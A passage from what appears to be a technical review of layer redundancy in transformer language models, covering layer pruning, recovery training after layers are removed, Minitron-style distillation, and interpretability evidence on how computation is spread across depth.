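where α limits how strongly the layer amplifies its input and ρ is the density of its connections. With α at 1, lowering ρ from 1 to 0.25 reduces this limit from 4 to 2.25.

In the trained models, more sparsity went with lower variance and with layers that did more distinct work. Combining several methods for increasing sparsity raised the accuracy of a 32-layer model by 4.6 points. However, weight decay and experts change how a model learns in other ways, so these results don't isolate the effect of variance.

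*Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) proposes replacing the usual normalisation with a bounded function, and proves that, with suitable settings, this gives a smaller output variance than LayerNorm Scaling. But reducing the variance further may not make deep layers more useful if variance is only loosely connected to how much they do.

*LayerRoPE* (2026) compares several designs at depths of up to 512 layers. Models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, whereas ordinary pre-norm models kept improving up to 256. The paper's own method, which widens the residual stream instead of damping what the layers add, kept improving almost up to 512. LayerNorm Scaling still broke down when each method used its own best learning rate, so poor tuning doesn't explain the result. The comparison tests whether training with more layers lowers the loss, not whether layers can be removed from a trained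 model. Even so, it is some evidence against the claim that pre-norm stops models from using their depth.

### Size and number of layers

Gromov and colleagues noticed that the larger Llama-2 models tolerated pruning better. They suggested that deeper models may have more redundant layers, or that smaller models may have trained on so much text for their size that fewer of their parameters are redundant.

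Comparing Llama-2 models can't separate these explanations, because size, depth and training tokens per parameter all change together. Meta trained every size on about two trillion tokens, or roughly 290 tokens per parameter for the 7B model, 150 for the 13B and 29 for the 70B. The same three models have 32, 40 and 80 layers.

Muhtar and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of depth by training models with 12 to 32 layers, using the same width and training recipe but choosing the best learning rate for each. They then replaced each layer with the linear function that best approximated it, and counted the layer as effective if the replacement raised the loss by more than 10%.

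| Layers | Parameters | Effective layers | Share effective | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.9bn | 12 | 100% | 13.72 |
| 16 | 1.2bn | 13 | 81% | 13.65 |
| 24 | 1.7bn | 15 | 63% | 13.53 |
| 32 | 2.3bn | 18 | 56% | 13.47 |

(The paper's text instead gives shares of 75% for the shallowest model and 53% for the deepest.)

Increasing depth from 12 to 32 layers added only six effective layers, which supports the idea that deeper models have more redundant layers. But the deeper models also had more parameters, so this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of depth. Replacing a layer with a linear function is also a milder test than deleting it, which leaves nothing in its place. A layer that can be replaced this way may still be essential.

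Garcia's replacement tests gave a similar result. In GPT-2, the distance between the two most similar layers fell from 0.099 in the 12-layer model to 0.036 with 24 layers and 0.017 with 36, then rose slightly to 0.020 with 48. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, which would lower the minimum even if typical pairs were no closer. Comparing two Pythia models avoids this problem because both have 24 layers. The distance between the closest neighbours was 0.137 in the model with 410 million parameters and 0.107 in the one with 1.4 billion, so greater width may also make layers somewhat easier to substitute.

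### Amount of training

The Pythia models also make it possible to study training on its own, because their developers published copies saved at intervals, called checkpoints. Comparing checkpoints of one model holds its size, depth and design fixed. Garcia measured replacement and interchange distances between neighbouring layers at five checkpoints and averaged the gap between the two:

| Model | Gap before training | Gap after 143,000 steps |
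|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.035 | 0.263 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.034 | 0.403 |

The gap grew about 7.5-fold in the smaller model and 11.7-fold in the larger one, though not at every step. By the end of training, replacing a layer with a copy of its neighbour did much more harm than swapping the two. This suggests that the layers had learned different functions, which fits the idea that longer training leaves less redundancy.

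A few pairs account for much of the increase. At the end of training, the median gap was 0.148 in the smaller model and 0.067 in the larger one, while the largest gaps were 1.96 and 2.36, respectively. Both models trained for the same number of steps, so the larger one had fewer training tokens per parameter, yet its average gap was bigger. Tokens per parameter alone therefore can't predict the gap.

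Garcia also trained pairs of small models that differed only in how they encode token position. The two encodings produced almost the same ratio of interchange to replacement distance, so position encoding is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap. Neither this experiment nor the checkpoint comparison shows whether layers become harder to delete during training, because replacement and deletion test different things.

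Some evidence also goes against the idea that heavier training makes layers harder to remove. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* compares the original LLaMA-7B with Llama-3.1-8B on a task of looking up the value stored under a key. In both models, removing one of the first few layers sharply reduced performance. The older model also got worse without certain middle layers, such as 8 and 10, while the newer one remained almost perfect.

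The researchers suggest that smaller models spread this ability over more layers, but these two models are nearly the same size. Meta trained the newer one on far more text, and it had more removable layers on this task. Meta also changed the data and parts of the design between the two versions, so the comparison can't show that the extra training caused the difference.

### Training a model to reason

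Distillation allows a cleaner comparison because the distilled model differs from the original only in its additional training. DeepSeek trained Llama-3.1-8B on answers written by its much larger reasoning model, R1. *Demystifying* deleted single layers from the original and distilled versions and tested both on GSM8K.

The distilled version scored higher on reasoning with all its layers in place and was slightly more robust to losing deep layers. But removing certain early or middle layers lowered accuracy by about 60 points in both versions.

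The researchers also replaced one attention matrix at a time in the distilled model with the matrix from the same layer of the original. Replacing matrices in early and middle layers lowered accuracy by up to 6 points, while replacing them in later layers had little effect. The improvements from distillation therefore seem to depend more on changes in those earlier layers. They conclude that distillation spreads reasoning more evenly over the layers, but the deletion results show only a small shift in that direction.

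Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) likewise found in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* that training models to write long chains of thought didn't increase their effective depth. Both results suggest that the layers a model needs depend more on its original training than on later reasoning training.

### Networks other than language transformers

Models without attention can have redundant layers too. Men and colleagues also pruned Mamba and RWKV, two language models that carry a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token. With about a quarter of the layers removed, Mamba kept 90% of its average score and RWKV kept 73%. Both models normalise each layer's input and add its output to a residual stream, so the growing-stream explanation could also apply to them.

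Mamba's advantage over RWKV may be smaller than it appears from these figures, because the intact Mamba model scored close to chance on MMLU. The two models also differ in design, size and training, so it isn't possible to tell from this comparison which of these matters.

Researchers have also removed 25% to 42% of the layers from speech models while keeping 95% of their performance, which suggests that many speech transformers have redundant layers too. But speech models differ from language models in their training task, data and tests. Removing 42% of a speech model's layers therefore doesn't show that it is more redundant than Mistral-7B, whose MMLU score collapsed when 35% of its layers were removed.

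## Recovery training after layers are removed

Recovery training, also called healing, trains a model further after layers are removed so that the remaining layers can adapt. Most of the shortened models described so far had no such training. Some researchers train for a few hours on one or two GPUs, while others use hundreds of GPUs and nearly 100 billion tokens. The results depend heavily on the method, and even a full recovery is weaker evidence about the deleted layers than it might seem.

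### What breaks at the cut

Deleting n layers, starting with layer l, gives the next layer x_l as input instead of the x_{l+n} it was trained on. Training can repair some of this difference more easily than the rest. Suppose the deleted layers added (0, 4) to the residual stream when the answer to a question was yes, and (0, 2) when it was no. Without them, the second number is too low by 3 on average. An earlier layer could fix that by learning to add (0, 3) every time. The next layer would then receive numbers in the range it was trained on, but its input still wouldn't indicate whether the answer was yes or no. To restore that information, a remaining layer would have to learn to compute the answer.

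Gromov and colleagues argue that a short period of training mainly repairs the mismatch at the cut. They tested two ways of shortening Llama-2-70B, removing a block of layers chosen by their angular distance measure and removing the deepest layers except the last. Without training, the second method did much worse, even when few layers were removed. After training, the two did about equally well on MMLU, BoolQ and next-token loss. They call this strong evidence that the training repairs the cut and doesn't add knowledge.

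The training was too short to teach the model much about the world. But the remaining layers might have learned to compute some of what the deleted layers computed, and equal scores can't rule that out. Gromov and colleagues suggest an additional training objective that would encourage this by penalising the squared difference between the original x_{l+n} and the stream that now reaches the same layer. The layers before the cut would then learn to reproduce what the deleted layers added.

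### Methods and their costs

| Study | What they trained | Amount of training | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gromov and colleagues | Adapters on a 4-bit model | 164 or 328 million tokens | One 40 GB GPU |
| Lu and colleagues | Output head and last three layers | About 13 million tokens, twice | Two GPUs for 2.2 hours |
| Shrestha and colleagues, main tests | Adapters on a 4-bit model | About 50,000 or 90,000 answers | One 80 GB GPU |
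| Sreenivas and colleagues | The whole shortened model | 94 billion tokens | 32 machines with eight GPUs each |

Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found in *Reassessing Layer Pruning in LLMs* that LoRA adapters weren't the best choice for recovery training. They removed the last eight layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had averaged 63.0% on eight multiple-choice tests when intact. The shortened model reached 52.7% with LoRA, 56.0% with ordinary training of only the output head (the unembedding matrix), and 58.1% when they also trained the last three remaining layers.

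The position of the cut may partly explain why training the head and its nearest layers beat LoRA. With the last eight layers gone, the head receives a residual stream it was not trained on, so these parts need the most adjustment. But training them also beat LoRA, by 57.0% to 48.0%, when Lu and colleagues used a gradient score to choose which layers to remove. It took 2.2 hours, compared with 2.9 for LoRA, and needed slightly more memory.

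The choice of training text made a larger difference. Training on Dolly, a set of general instructions, gave an average of 59.8%, compared with 41.7% for MMLU's own training questions. Dolly gave a higher score even on MMLU itself, 67.5% compared with 58.9%.

Another approach is to fit a small substitute for the missing layers. LLM-Streamline replaces a run of layers with a single lightweight one. Wang, Shen and colleagues similarly train each layer merged with CoMe so that its output resembles that of the group it replaced. Training the merged layers one at a time saves memory, but training them together usually works better. With 30% of Llama-2-7B's parameters removed, their model kept 83% of its original average accuracy.

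Distillation usually compares the final predictions instead. The shortened model learns to match the next-token probabilities of the original model, called the teacher. Ordinary training text provides only one correct token at each position, whereas the teacher provides a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

### Learning from the intact model's answers

Shrestha and colleagues used a form of distillation that takes less computation and needs only the teacher's written answers. They took the prompts from a public dataset, discarded its answers, and had the teacher, the intact model, write new ones. They then trained the shortened model on those answers, whether or not they were correct.

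This worked much better than training on the dataset's own answers. For a Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a quarter of its layers removed by Block Influence, training this way on the Alpaca dataset raised the share of classification (multiple-choice) accuracy retained from 65.5% to 91.4%. A larger dataset, Dolci, was better for written answers. The table shows the share of their original scores that four instruction-tuned models kept after training on Dolci. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are programming tests.

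| Model | Classification average | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | XSum | Written average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 76% | 63% | 39% | 75% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81% | 33% | 28% | 40% | 86% | 47% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 86% | 26% | 39% | 30% | 88% | 46% |
| Mistral-7B | 82% | 40% | 51% | 72% | 7% | 42% |

Guessing inflates the classification figures. Llama's average fell from about 64% to 59%, but random guessing would score about 32% on these tests, so the model kept roughly 84% of its margin above chance. That is still well above the 63% it kept on written tasks.

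The average across written tasks hides large differences between models. Mistral-7B kept 72% of its score on one programming test but only 7% on summarisation, whereas Qwen2.5-7B kept most of its summarisation score but only a third of its GSM8K score.

Training also restored some basic skills better than others. In Qwen2.5-7B, it raised first-token accuracy on simple sums from 37% to 74% and accuracy on written answers from 22% to 59%, recovering a little under two-thirds of the loss in each format. On the missing-bracket test, it raised accuracy only from 40% to 49.5% and recovered about one-fifth of the loss.

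Removing fewer layers made recovery easier but sped the models up less. After recovery training, the Llama model kept 86% of its average written score with two layers removed and 63% with eight removed. Removing about a tenth of the layers made the Llama and Qwen models 8% to 13% faster, while removing a quarter made them about 30% faster.

### Training on the test's own subject

Adapters and general prompts might have been too weak to restore mathematical reasoning, so Shrestha and colleagues tried a more favourable setting. They had the intact models generate eight answers to every problem in GSM8K's training set, nearly 60,000 in total. They then trained all the weights of each shortened model for two passes over 90% of those answers. The shortened models were Qwen with seven layers removed, and Llama and Mistral with eight removed from each. For Qwen, they even chose which layers to remove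 based on their effect on GSM8K.

Llama's score rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, and Qwen's from 2.1% to 65.2%, but neither came close to its original score. The table also shows scores for the same kind of shortened model after adapter training on the more general Dolci prompts.

| Model | Intact | All weights, GSM8K answers | Adapters, general answers | Accuracy of the GSM8K training answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
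| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 51.5% | 60.1% | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.4% | 65.2% | 51.9% | 94.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1% | 11.3% | About 18% | 42.6% |

The scores in the third column are the highest at any point in training, so they are slightly inflated. Even so, general training did better for Llama and Mistral. The GSM8K runs therefore don't show the most those models can recover, even though their training data matches the test more closely. A damaged model may learn less from a narrow set of problems than from a wide one. Wrong answers in the training data might explain some of Mistral's poor result, but they can't explain much of Llama's or Qwen's.

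Shrestha and colleagues took a Qwen model with seven layers removed by Block Influence and trained it on one million of the intact model's answers, about ten times the usual amount. The extra data raised its GSM8K score from 29.4% to 47.9%, but its MBPP+ score fell from 31.5% to 20.6% and its summaries got worse. The average share retained on written tasks therefore barely changed, from 46.8% to 48.0%. They conclude that the gap isn't caused by too little recovery data. The average supports this, but the GSM8K gain suggests that maths could improve further with more training.

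Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching the right answer, gave mixed results. In Qwen, it raised GSM8K performance from 33% to 42% of the original model's. In a Mistral model with seven layers removed, it raised accuracy to 28.5%, about 62% of the original score, but accuracy fell sharply when training continued past 1,500 steps.

Wang and colleagues had even less success with long reasoning. They trained shortened versions of Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B on 1,000 reasoning examples, using either LoRA or all the weights, and then on 10,000 examples using all the weights. Training on 10,000 examples worked best, and it helped most when two or three layers were missing. Even then, the shortened Qwen3-8B performed far worse than the original, and the gap widened as the models were given more tokens for reasoning. With one layer missing, training brought small and inconsistent gains.

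For the LoRA runs, Wang and colleagues picked the best learning rate separately on each of the three tests, which should have made the results look better. Ten thousand examples is still very little training, and Wang and colleagues don't rule out that retraining on a much larger scale could restore long reasoning.

### Minitron: half the layers and 94 billion tokens

The best evidence of recovery on that scale comes from Nvidia's Minitron models. In *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) removed 16 consecutive layers from the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B. They chose the block whose removal left the highest accuracy on Winogrande, a two-option test of common sense. Accuracy was 59.5% without that block, but it fell to chance level when they instead removed 16 layers chosen individually. The difference persisted during retraining.

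They didn't have Meta's training data, so they first trained the intact model on about 100 billion tokens of their own data to make it a better teacher. They then distilled its predictions into the shortened model for 94 billion tokens. For comparison, they made a second model that kept all 32 layers but made them narrower. It also had 4.5 billion parameters and received the same distillation.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Half the layers | Narrower layers |
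|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.3 | 58.7 | 60.5 |
| HellaSwag | 81.8 | 73.2 | 76.1 |
| GSM8K | 48.6 | 16.8 | 41.2 |
| MBPP (programming) | 42.3 | 30.7 | 32.4 |
| After instruction training: MMLU | 69.4 | 61.2 | 59.9 |
| After instruction training: GSM8K | 83.8 | 71.1 | 79.8 |
| After instruction training: MBPP | 72.8 | 60.3 | 65.1 |

After distillation alone, the half-depth model kept most of its MMLU score but only about a third of its GSM8K score. Sreenivas and colleagues then trained it on maths, code and instructions, and after that on preferences between answers, in two rounds. This raised its GSM8K score to 71.1, which is 85% of the score of Meta's own instruction-tuned model. The models were given five worked examples in the earlier GSM8K test and none in the later one, so the rise from 16.8 to 71.1 isn't an exact measure of the gain. The later score still shows that a model with half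 its layers can learn to solve most grade-school maths problems in writing.

Shrestha and colleagues got much weaker results with the same half-depth model. They started from the public version, which had been through distillation but not the later stages, and trained it on the intact model's answers to the Dolci prompts. The retrained model scored 23.9% on GSM8K and 15.3% on MBPP+ and still had trouble with simple sums.

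They describe the GSM8K score of 23.9% as 49% of the baseline. That implies a baseline close to the 48.6% that Sreenivas and colleagues report for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which had no instruction training. The score is only 30% of the instruction-tuned version's 79.3%. Sreenivas and colleagues reached 71.1% by training the same network differently, so 23.9% isn't its ceiling.

Shrestha and colleagues treat Minitron as suggestive because it differs from their other models in the share of layers removed, how the layers were chosen, the data and the training stages. They also say their experiments show only that recovery is limited with modest resources, not that it is impossible. Minitron is the most successful case, and they know of no other public model that combines heavy layer removal with distillation on that scale.

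### Removing layers or narrowing them

In Minitron, narrowing the layers preserved performance on written maths much better than deleting half of them. After instruction training, the difference shrank from 24 points to 9, and the half-depth model was slightly ahead on MMLU. The half-depth model also ran at 2.7 times the speed of the original, compared with 1.8 times for the narrower model.

The distillation method may have put the half-depth model at a disadvantage. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), which introduced the Minitron method, recommends making layers narrower rather than removing them in models of up to 15 billion parameters. It also recommends that when many layers are removed, the pruned model be trained to match the teacher's internal states as well as its predictions. Sreenivas and colleagues trained both models to match only the teacher's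 predictions.

In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) help explain why narrowing works better. They trained a model with Llama-3.1-8B's design on 200 billion tokens, shortened or narrowed it to about half its size, and retrained it on another 50 billion without a teacher. They also trained models of the same shapes from random weights. The table shows average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests.

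| Shape | Random start, 50bn tokens | Cut-down model, 50bn more tokens | Random start, 250bn tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers at full width | 60.7% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| 32 narrower layers | 59.9% | 66.3% | 67.5% |
| 32 full-width layers, half the weights set to zero | 61.6% | 68.1% | 67.2% |

(The last row is for a method called Wanda, which removes individual weights.)

When trained from random weights on 50 billion tokens, the 16-layer model did about as well as the narrower one, so its shape was no obvious handicap at that budget. Starting from the larger model's weights instead added 6.4 points for the narrower model but only 3.7 for the 16-layer one. Deleting layers therefore seems to preserve less of what the original model learned than narrowing the model does, perhaps because it breaks up the sequence in which the layers worked.

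Shape may matter more with longer training, since the narrower model was 1.3 points ahead after 250 billion tokens. Xu and colleagues trained each model only once, so a difference that small could partly be due to chance.

Inherited weights also helped less as more layers were removed. With only two of the 32 layers left, the cut-down model did no better than one that started from random weights.

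### What a recovered model proves

The last column of that table is evidence against treating recovery as proof of redundancy. A 16-layer model that started from random weights scored 66.2%, higher than the 64.4% of the model made by deleting 16 layers. The randomly initialized model contained nothing from the original, so we can't infer from its score whether the original's layers were doing anything. We can't infer that from the recovered model's score either, because it too measures what 16 layers can learn to do.

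In the yes-or-no example, only the deleted layers computed the answer, but with enough training another layer could learn to do it, and accuracy would return to 100%. The deleted layers would then look redundant even though the original model had depended on them completely.

How quickly a model recovers is better evidence, because relearning a complex skill should take longer than correcting a constant shift. Limiting what the training can change would provide even better evidence. If adding one fixed vector where the layers were removed restored the score, those layers probably weren't computing much that the task needed. Training every weight on 94 billion tokens gives the other layers far more opportunity to learn what the deleted layers did.

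Recovery results are easier to interpret when the intact model gets the same extra training, since the training might raise scores by itself. In Lu and colleagues' test, the intact Llama model improved only from 63.0% to 63.4% when they trained its head and last three layers, and to 63.5% with LoRA. The shortened model's 58.1% was still about five points lower. The comparison matters more in cases like Garcia's test on Qwen3-8B, described earlier, where LoRA training lowered the intact model's perplexity by more than six points.

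Without this comparison, it can be unclear what caused a score, whether good or bad. When Shrestha and colleagues trained the shortened Llama on Dolci's own answers, it kept only 7% of its XSum score. Training on the intact model's answers to the same prompts raised that to 75%. The same layers were missing both times, so the 7% result may have had more to do with the style of Dolci's answers than with the deletion. Training the intact model on Dolci's answers would have helped to show whether it did.

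The second comparison is with a model of the same depth trained from scratch, and the result depends on how long that model is trained. Xu and colleagues' shortened 16-layer model did better than the one trained from scratch when both trained on 50 billion tokens, but worse when the latter also trained on the 200 billion used to train the larger model. Based on their figures for computation per step, the longer run from scratch took about 40% less computation in total than training the larger model and then shortening it, because every token passed through a smaller model. Shortening still takes less computation for someone who already has a good large model, since its original training is already done.

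| Study | Intact model given the same training? | Same shape trained from scratch? | Written maths tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Xu and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Sreenivas and colleagues | Partly | Only for a narrowed model | Yes |
| Shrestha and colleagues | No | No | Yes |

Sreenivas and colleagues' partial controls come from another model, Mistral NeMo 12B, which they narrowed to 8 billion parameters without removing layers. With the same distillation, starting from the original model's weights worked better than starting from random ones. They also trained the intact 12B model on about 100 billion extra tokens, and its GSM8K score barely changed, from 56.4 to 55.7. The narrowed model reached 58.5, but it had trained on 380 billion tokens. Its lead could come from that additional training, so it doesn't show that the removed parameters were useless.

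Shrestha and colleagues need the first control less in their main tests because the training answers came from the intact model, and training that model on its own answers would mostly teach it to do what it already did. But they include no model trained from scratch, so their results can't show whether a 24-layer network would struggle with GSM8K regardless of how it was trained.

Failed recovery is also hard to interpret. A shortened Mistral-7B scored 11.3% on GSM8K after one kind of training, about 18% after another and 28.5% after a third. If the researchers had tried only the first, the missing layers would have looked much harder to replace.

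## What the findings show about computation across depth

Recovery experiments show what a shortened model can learn, but not how computation is distributed across the intact model's layers. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) compares three accounts of that distribution.

Under composition, later layers use results that earlier layers computed. To work out (7 + 5) − 6, one layer might produce 12 and a later one subtract 6. Under the smooth-path account, each layer moves the residual stream a short step along a curve, much as a computer simulates a thrown ball by updating its position many times a second. Under averaging, many layers make rough versions of the same correction, and their errors partly cancel.

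| Test | Composition | Smooth path | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one layer | Severe damage if later layers need its result | Little damage, as only one short step is missing | Little damage, as other layers make similar corrections |
| Swap two neighbours | Severe damage if one needs the other's result | Little damage, as neighbouring steps are alike | Little damage, as order hardly matters |
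| Compare neighbouring updates | No fixed pattern | They point in similar directions | Their directions are mostly unrelated |
| Train a deeper model | It can do new kinds of computation | It takes shorter, more accurate steps | It has more estimates to average |

Models tolerate swaps of neighbouring middle layers, which fits both the smooth-path and averaging accounts. Deleting layers can't distinguish the two either. All three accounts could also be true of a single model, with different layers working in different ways.

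### The averaging account before language models

The idea that layers act as an ensemble comes from research on image recognition. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied networks that add each block's output to a running vector, as transformers do. With two blocks, the output is

x + f_1(x) + f_2(x + f_1(x))

If f_2 were linear, f_2(x + f_1(x)) would split into f_2(x) + f_2(f_1(x)). The input would then have four paths to the output: through neither block, through the first alone, through the second alone, or through both. With n blocks there are 2^n paths, and deleting a block removes half of them. Real blocks aren't linear, so the paths don't contribute separate terms, and the path count is only a rough guide to how much a deletion matters.

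The experiments still supported the idea. In a 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks, deleting any one block had no noticeable effect, except for the few blocks that shrink the image. Deleting any layer of an ordinary 15-layer network, which has no running vector, reduced its accuracy to chance. As Veit and colleagues deleted more blocks from the residual network, or shuffled their order, errors rose smoothly.

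The error rate can rise smoothly and still rise a lot. With ten blocks removed, the network misclassified about 20% of the images. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) lists an error rate of 6.4% for an intact network of the same depth and type.

That paper also tested whether width could replace depth. A 14-layer network with ten parallel branches in each block had an error rate of 6.42%, nearly matching the 110-layer network with the same number of parameters. An 8-layer version did worse, at 7.37%. *On residual network depth* (2025) describes a similar result in which a much wider and shallower network outperformed a very deep, thin one. These comparisons show that a shallow network can learn the task, but a deep network might still solve it in a different way.

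Lad and colleagues apply the ensemble idea to only part of a language model. They propose that early layers join word fragments into words and names, and that the next layers build features of the text. From about halfway through the model, groups of neurons raise or lower the probabilities of particular tokens, rather like a vote, and the last layer sharpens the result. They describe the boundaries between these stages as fuzzy.

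### What changes when a layer is skipped

Csordás and colleagues looked for composition more directly, by testing whether later layers respond when an earlier one is missing. They ran a text through a model and recorded the residual stream at every layer. They then ran the same text with layer s skipped and measured how much each later layer l changed what it added:

effect of s on l = ‖f_l(x_l) − f_l(x̄_l)‖ / ‖f_l(x_l)‖

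Here x̄_l is the stream that reaches layer l in the second run. An effect of 0 means layer l added exactly the same vector as before, and an effect of 1 means the change was as large as the layer's usual output. They took the highest value over all tokens and texts, because a late layer might be needed only occasionally.

The main tests used ten GSM8K problems and Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. Skipping a layer in the first half strongly affected later layers. Skipping one in the second half affected later layers much less, yet it changed the model's predictions about as much as skipping an early layer did. This suggests that the late layers were important to the predictions, but that other layers mostly did not depend on their output.

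In a second version of the test, they skipped the layer only for tokens up to a chosen position and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect on later layers or on predictions, except for a few layers at the very top.

Late layers matter for predicting the next token but contribute little to the model's predictions of the tokens after it. This explains why some studies find late layers essential and others find them unimportant.

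The transformer's design explains part of this. Attention in each layer reads the other tokens' streams as they stand at that depth. Whatever layer 70 adds to a token can therefore reach later tokens only through attention in layers 71 to 80, while an early layer's contribution can reach them through many more layers. This alone would make the effect fade gradually with depth, but the drop in Llama 3.1 70B is sharp and comes near the middle, with dozens of layers still above it.

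These tests also used fixed text. When a model writes its own answer, a late layer with almost no direct effect on later tokens can still ruin a long solution by changing which token the model adds to the text. This may be one reason deleting late layers often looks safe on MMLU but unsafe on GSM8K.

### The shift near the middle

Other measures change at about the same depth in Llama 3.1 70B. The size of what each layer adds, relative to the residual stream, drops sharply around the middle and recovers only in the last few layers. The stream's growth would explain a gradual decline but not such a sudden one.

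The direction of each layer's contribution also changes with depth. Csordás and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each layer's contribution and the residual stream it was added to. A negative value suggests that the layer is erasing something already in the stream, while a positive value suggests that it is strengthening something already there. After an early positive stretch, most layers in the first half had negative values, and the values turned positive around the middle. The measure could be misleading for a layer that erases one feature while writing another.

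Csordás and colleagues also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there. They compared the five most probable tokens at each layer with the model's final top five. The overlap began to rise sharply at about the depth where layers stopped affecting later tokens. They conclude that the second half of the model mainly refines the probabilities for the next token.

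Refinement can still determine what the model writes. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, applied the same lens to questions about family relationships. On the hardest ones, the correct answer was the top token up to 50% of the time in the middle layers of Phi-4-Reasoning, a Microsoft model, but 10% of the time at the last layer. The model often output a blank line to fill in instead, perhaps because it was predicting text for a different prompt format.

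Qwen 3 32B, a 64-layer model that Csordás and colleagues tested, behaved differently from the others. Its early layers hardly built on one another's results from previous tokens. The model began to combine information from earlier tokens only at around layer 40, mostly in a single layer. After that, nearly all the earlier layers' contributions mattered. The last layers again had little effect on later tokens, but the model used all its layers, and the late ones added more than the early ones. A mid-depth shift is therefore common in the models tested so far, but not inevitable.

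*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports a broadly similar underuse of depth in protein models across several training objectives, so predicting the next token can't be the only cause.

### Matching a shallow model to a deep one

If extra layers allowed new kinds of computation, a deep model's early layers should resemble the same-numbered layers of a shallow model, and its last layers should have no counterpart in the shallow model. To test this, Csordás and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's residual stream from the smaller model's.

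Layers in the two models matched best at the same relative depth. For example, a layer halfway up the small model best predicted the residual stream about halfway up the large one. The researchers infer that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers, with each layer making a smaller change.

This result comes from one pair of models, and the larger one is also wider. The maps compare streams, which include everything earlier layers added. A close match between two streams therefore doesn't show that the layers producing them do the same thing. A rare but important computation could also have little effect on the average prediction error.

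Deeper models still perform better. Csordás and colleagues found that depth was a highly significant predictor of performance across 132 base models on a public leaderboard, even after they controlled for width. The extra layers seem to help even if they don't do a new kind of computation.

### Effective depth across sizes and training

Hu and colleagues used some of these measurements to estimate effective depth, the number of layers before a model moves from building features to refining its prediction. They located the transition in three ways: where the cosine similarity turns positive, where the KL divergence between the logit lens and the final prediction falls below half its maximum, and where the top-5 overlap first exceeds 0.3. The table gives the results for base models on GSM8K as a share of total depth.

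| Model | Layers | Cosine turns positive | KL divergence halves | Overlap exceeds 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28 | 61% | 82% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28 | 43% | 86% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 65% | 85% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 73% | 91% | 94% |

They conclude that the share of effective layers stays roughly constant as models grow, so larger models have more effective layers and more ineffective ones. The three measures give different counts, though. In the 32B model, the transition comes after about 47 layers by one measure and about 60 by another. By top-5 overlap, almost the whole model counts as effective, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the second half only refines.

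The lens itself may cause some of this disagreement, because it can read a prediction only if the stream is in a form that the unembedding matrix can use. Curth and colleagues found that answers became readable at quite different depths in different model families, and latest in Qwen2.5. A late reading might mean that the answer forms late, or that the model stores it in another form until then.

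Models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 to write long chains of reasoning had about the same effective depth as their base models. For the 14B model on GSM8K, the cosine measure placed the transition at 65% of the layers both before and after distillation. For the smallest distilled model, however, the KL measure gave 7%, while the other two gave 61% and 86%. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. Still, most of the figures suggest that these models improved by writing more steps rather than by doing more computation within each step.

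### Whether harder problems use more layers

If a model works through a problem one step per layer, it should rely on later layers for problems with more steps. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score that, like the one Kapl and colleagues used, rises when later layers matter more. The score didn't rise with the difficulty of competition maths problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question. Hu and colleagues also found no consistent increase as tasks went from everyday reasoning in HellaSwag to grade-school maths and then to competition maths.

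Csordás and colleagues also replaced the residual stream at a single token with an uninformative average, layer by layer, to see how deep into the model that token still affected the result. In a simple sum, Llama 3.1 8B depended on all the numbers until about the middle of the model. The numbers used in later steps didn't stay important for longer than the others, whereas they would have if the model were completing one step after another.

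Curth and colleagues used a more controlled task and got a partly different result. Each of their stories links people through a chain of 2 to 10 family relationships, and the model has to name the relationship between two of them in a single token. In the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy under the logit lens began to rise several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference, but they also did badly on the task overall.

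Curth and colleagues then changed one relationship in a story and restored the original residual stream at one token and one layer at a time, to see where this brought back the original answer. In longer stories, information about the changed word generally began to move into other tokens at earlier layers. They suggest that Hu et al. missed such differences because they averaged their measures over many answer tokens and defined difficulty more loosely.

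Differences in depth may also be small because a transformer can combine facts in parallel. Given a chain of eight relationships, one round could combine neighbouring pairs into four, the next could reduce these to two, and a third could give the answer. Doubling the length of the chain therefore adds only one round, which could easily go unnoticed in a model with 80 layers. A depth score that stays flat as chains get longer is evidence against solving one step per layer, but weaker evidence against composition in general.

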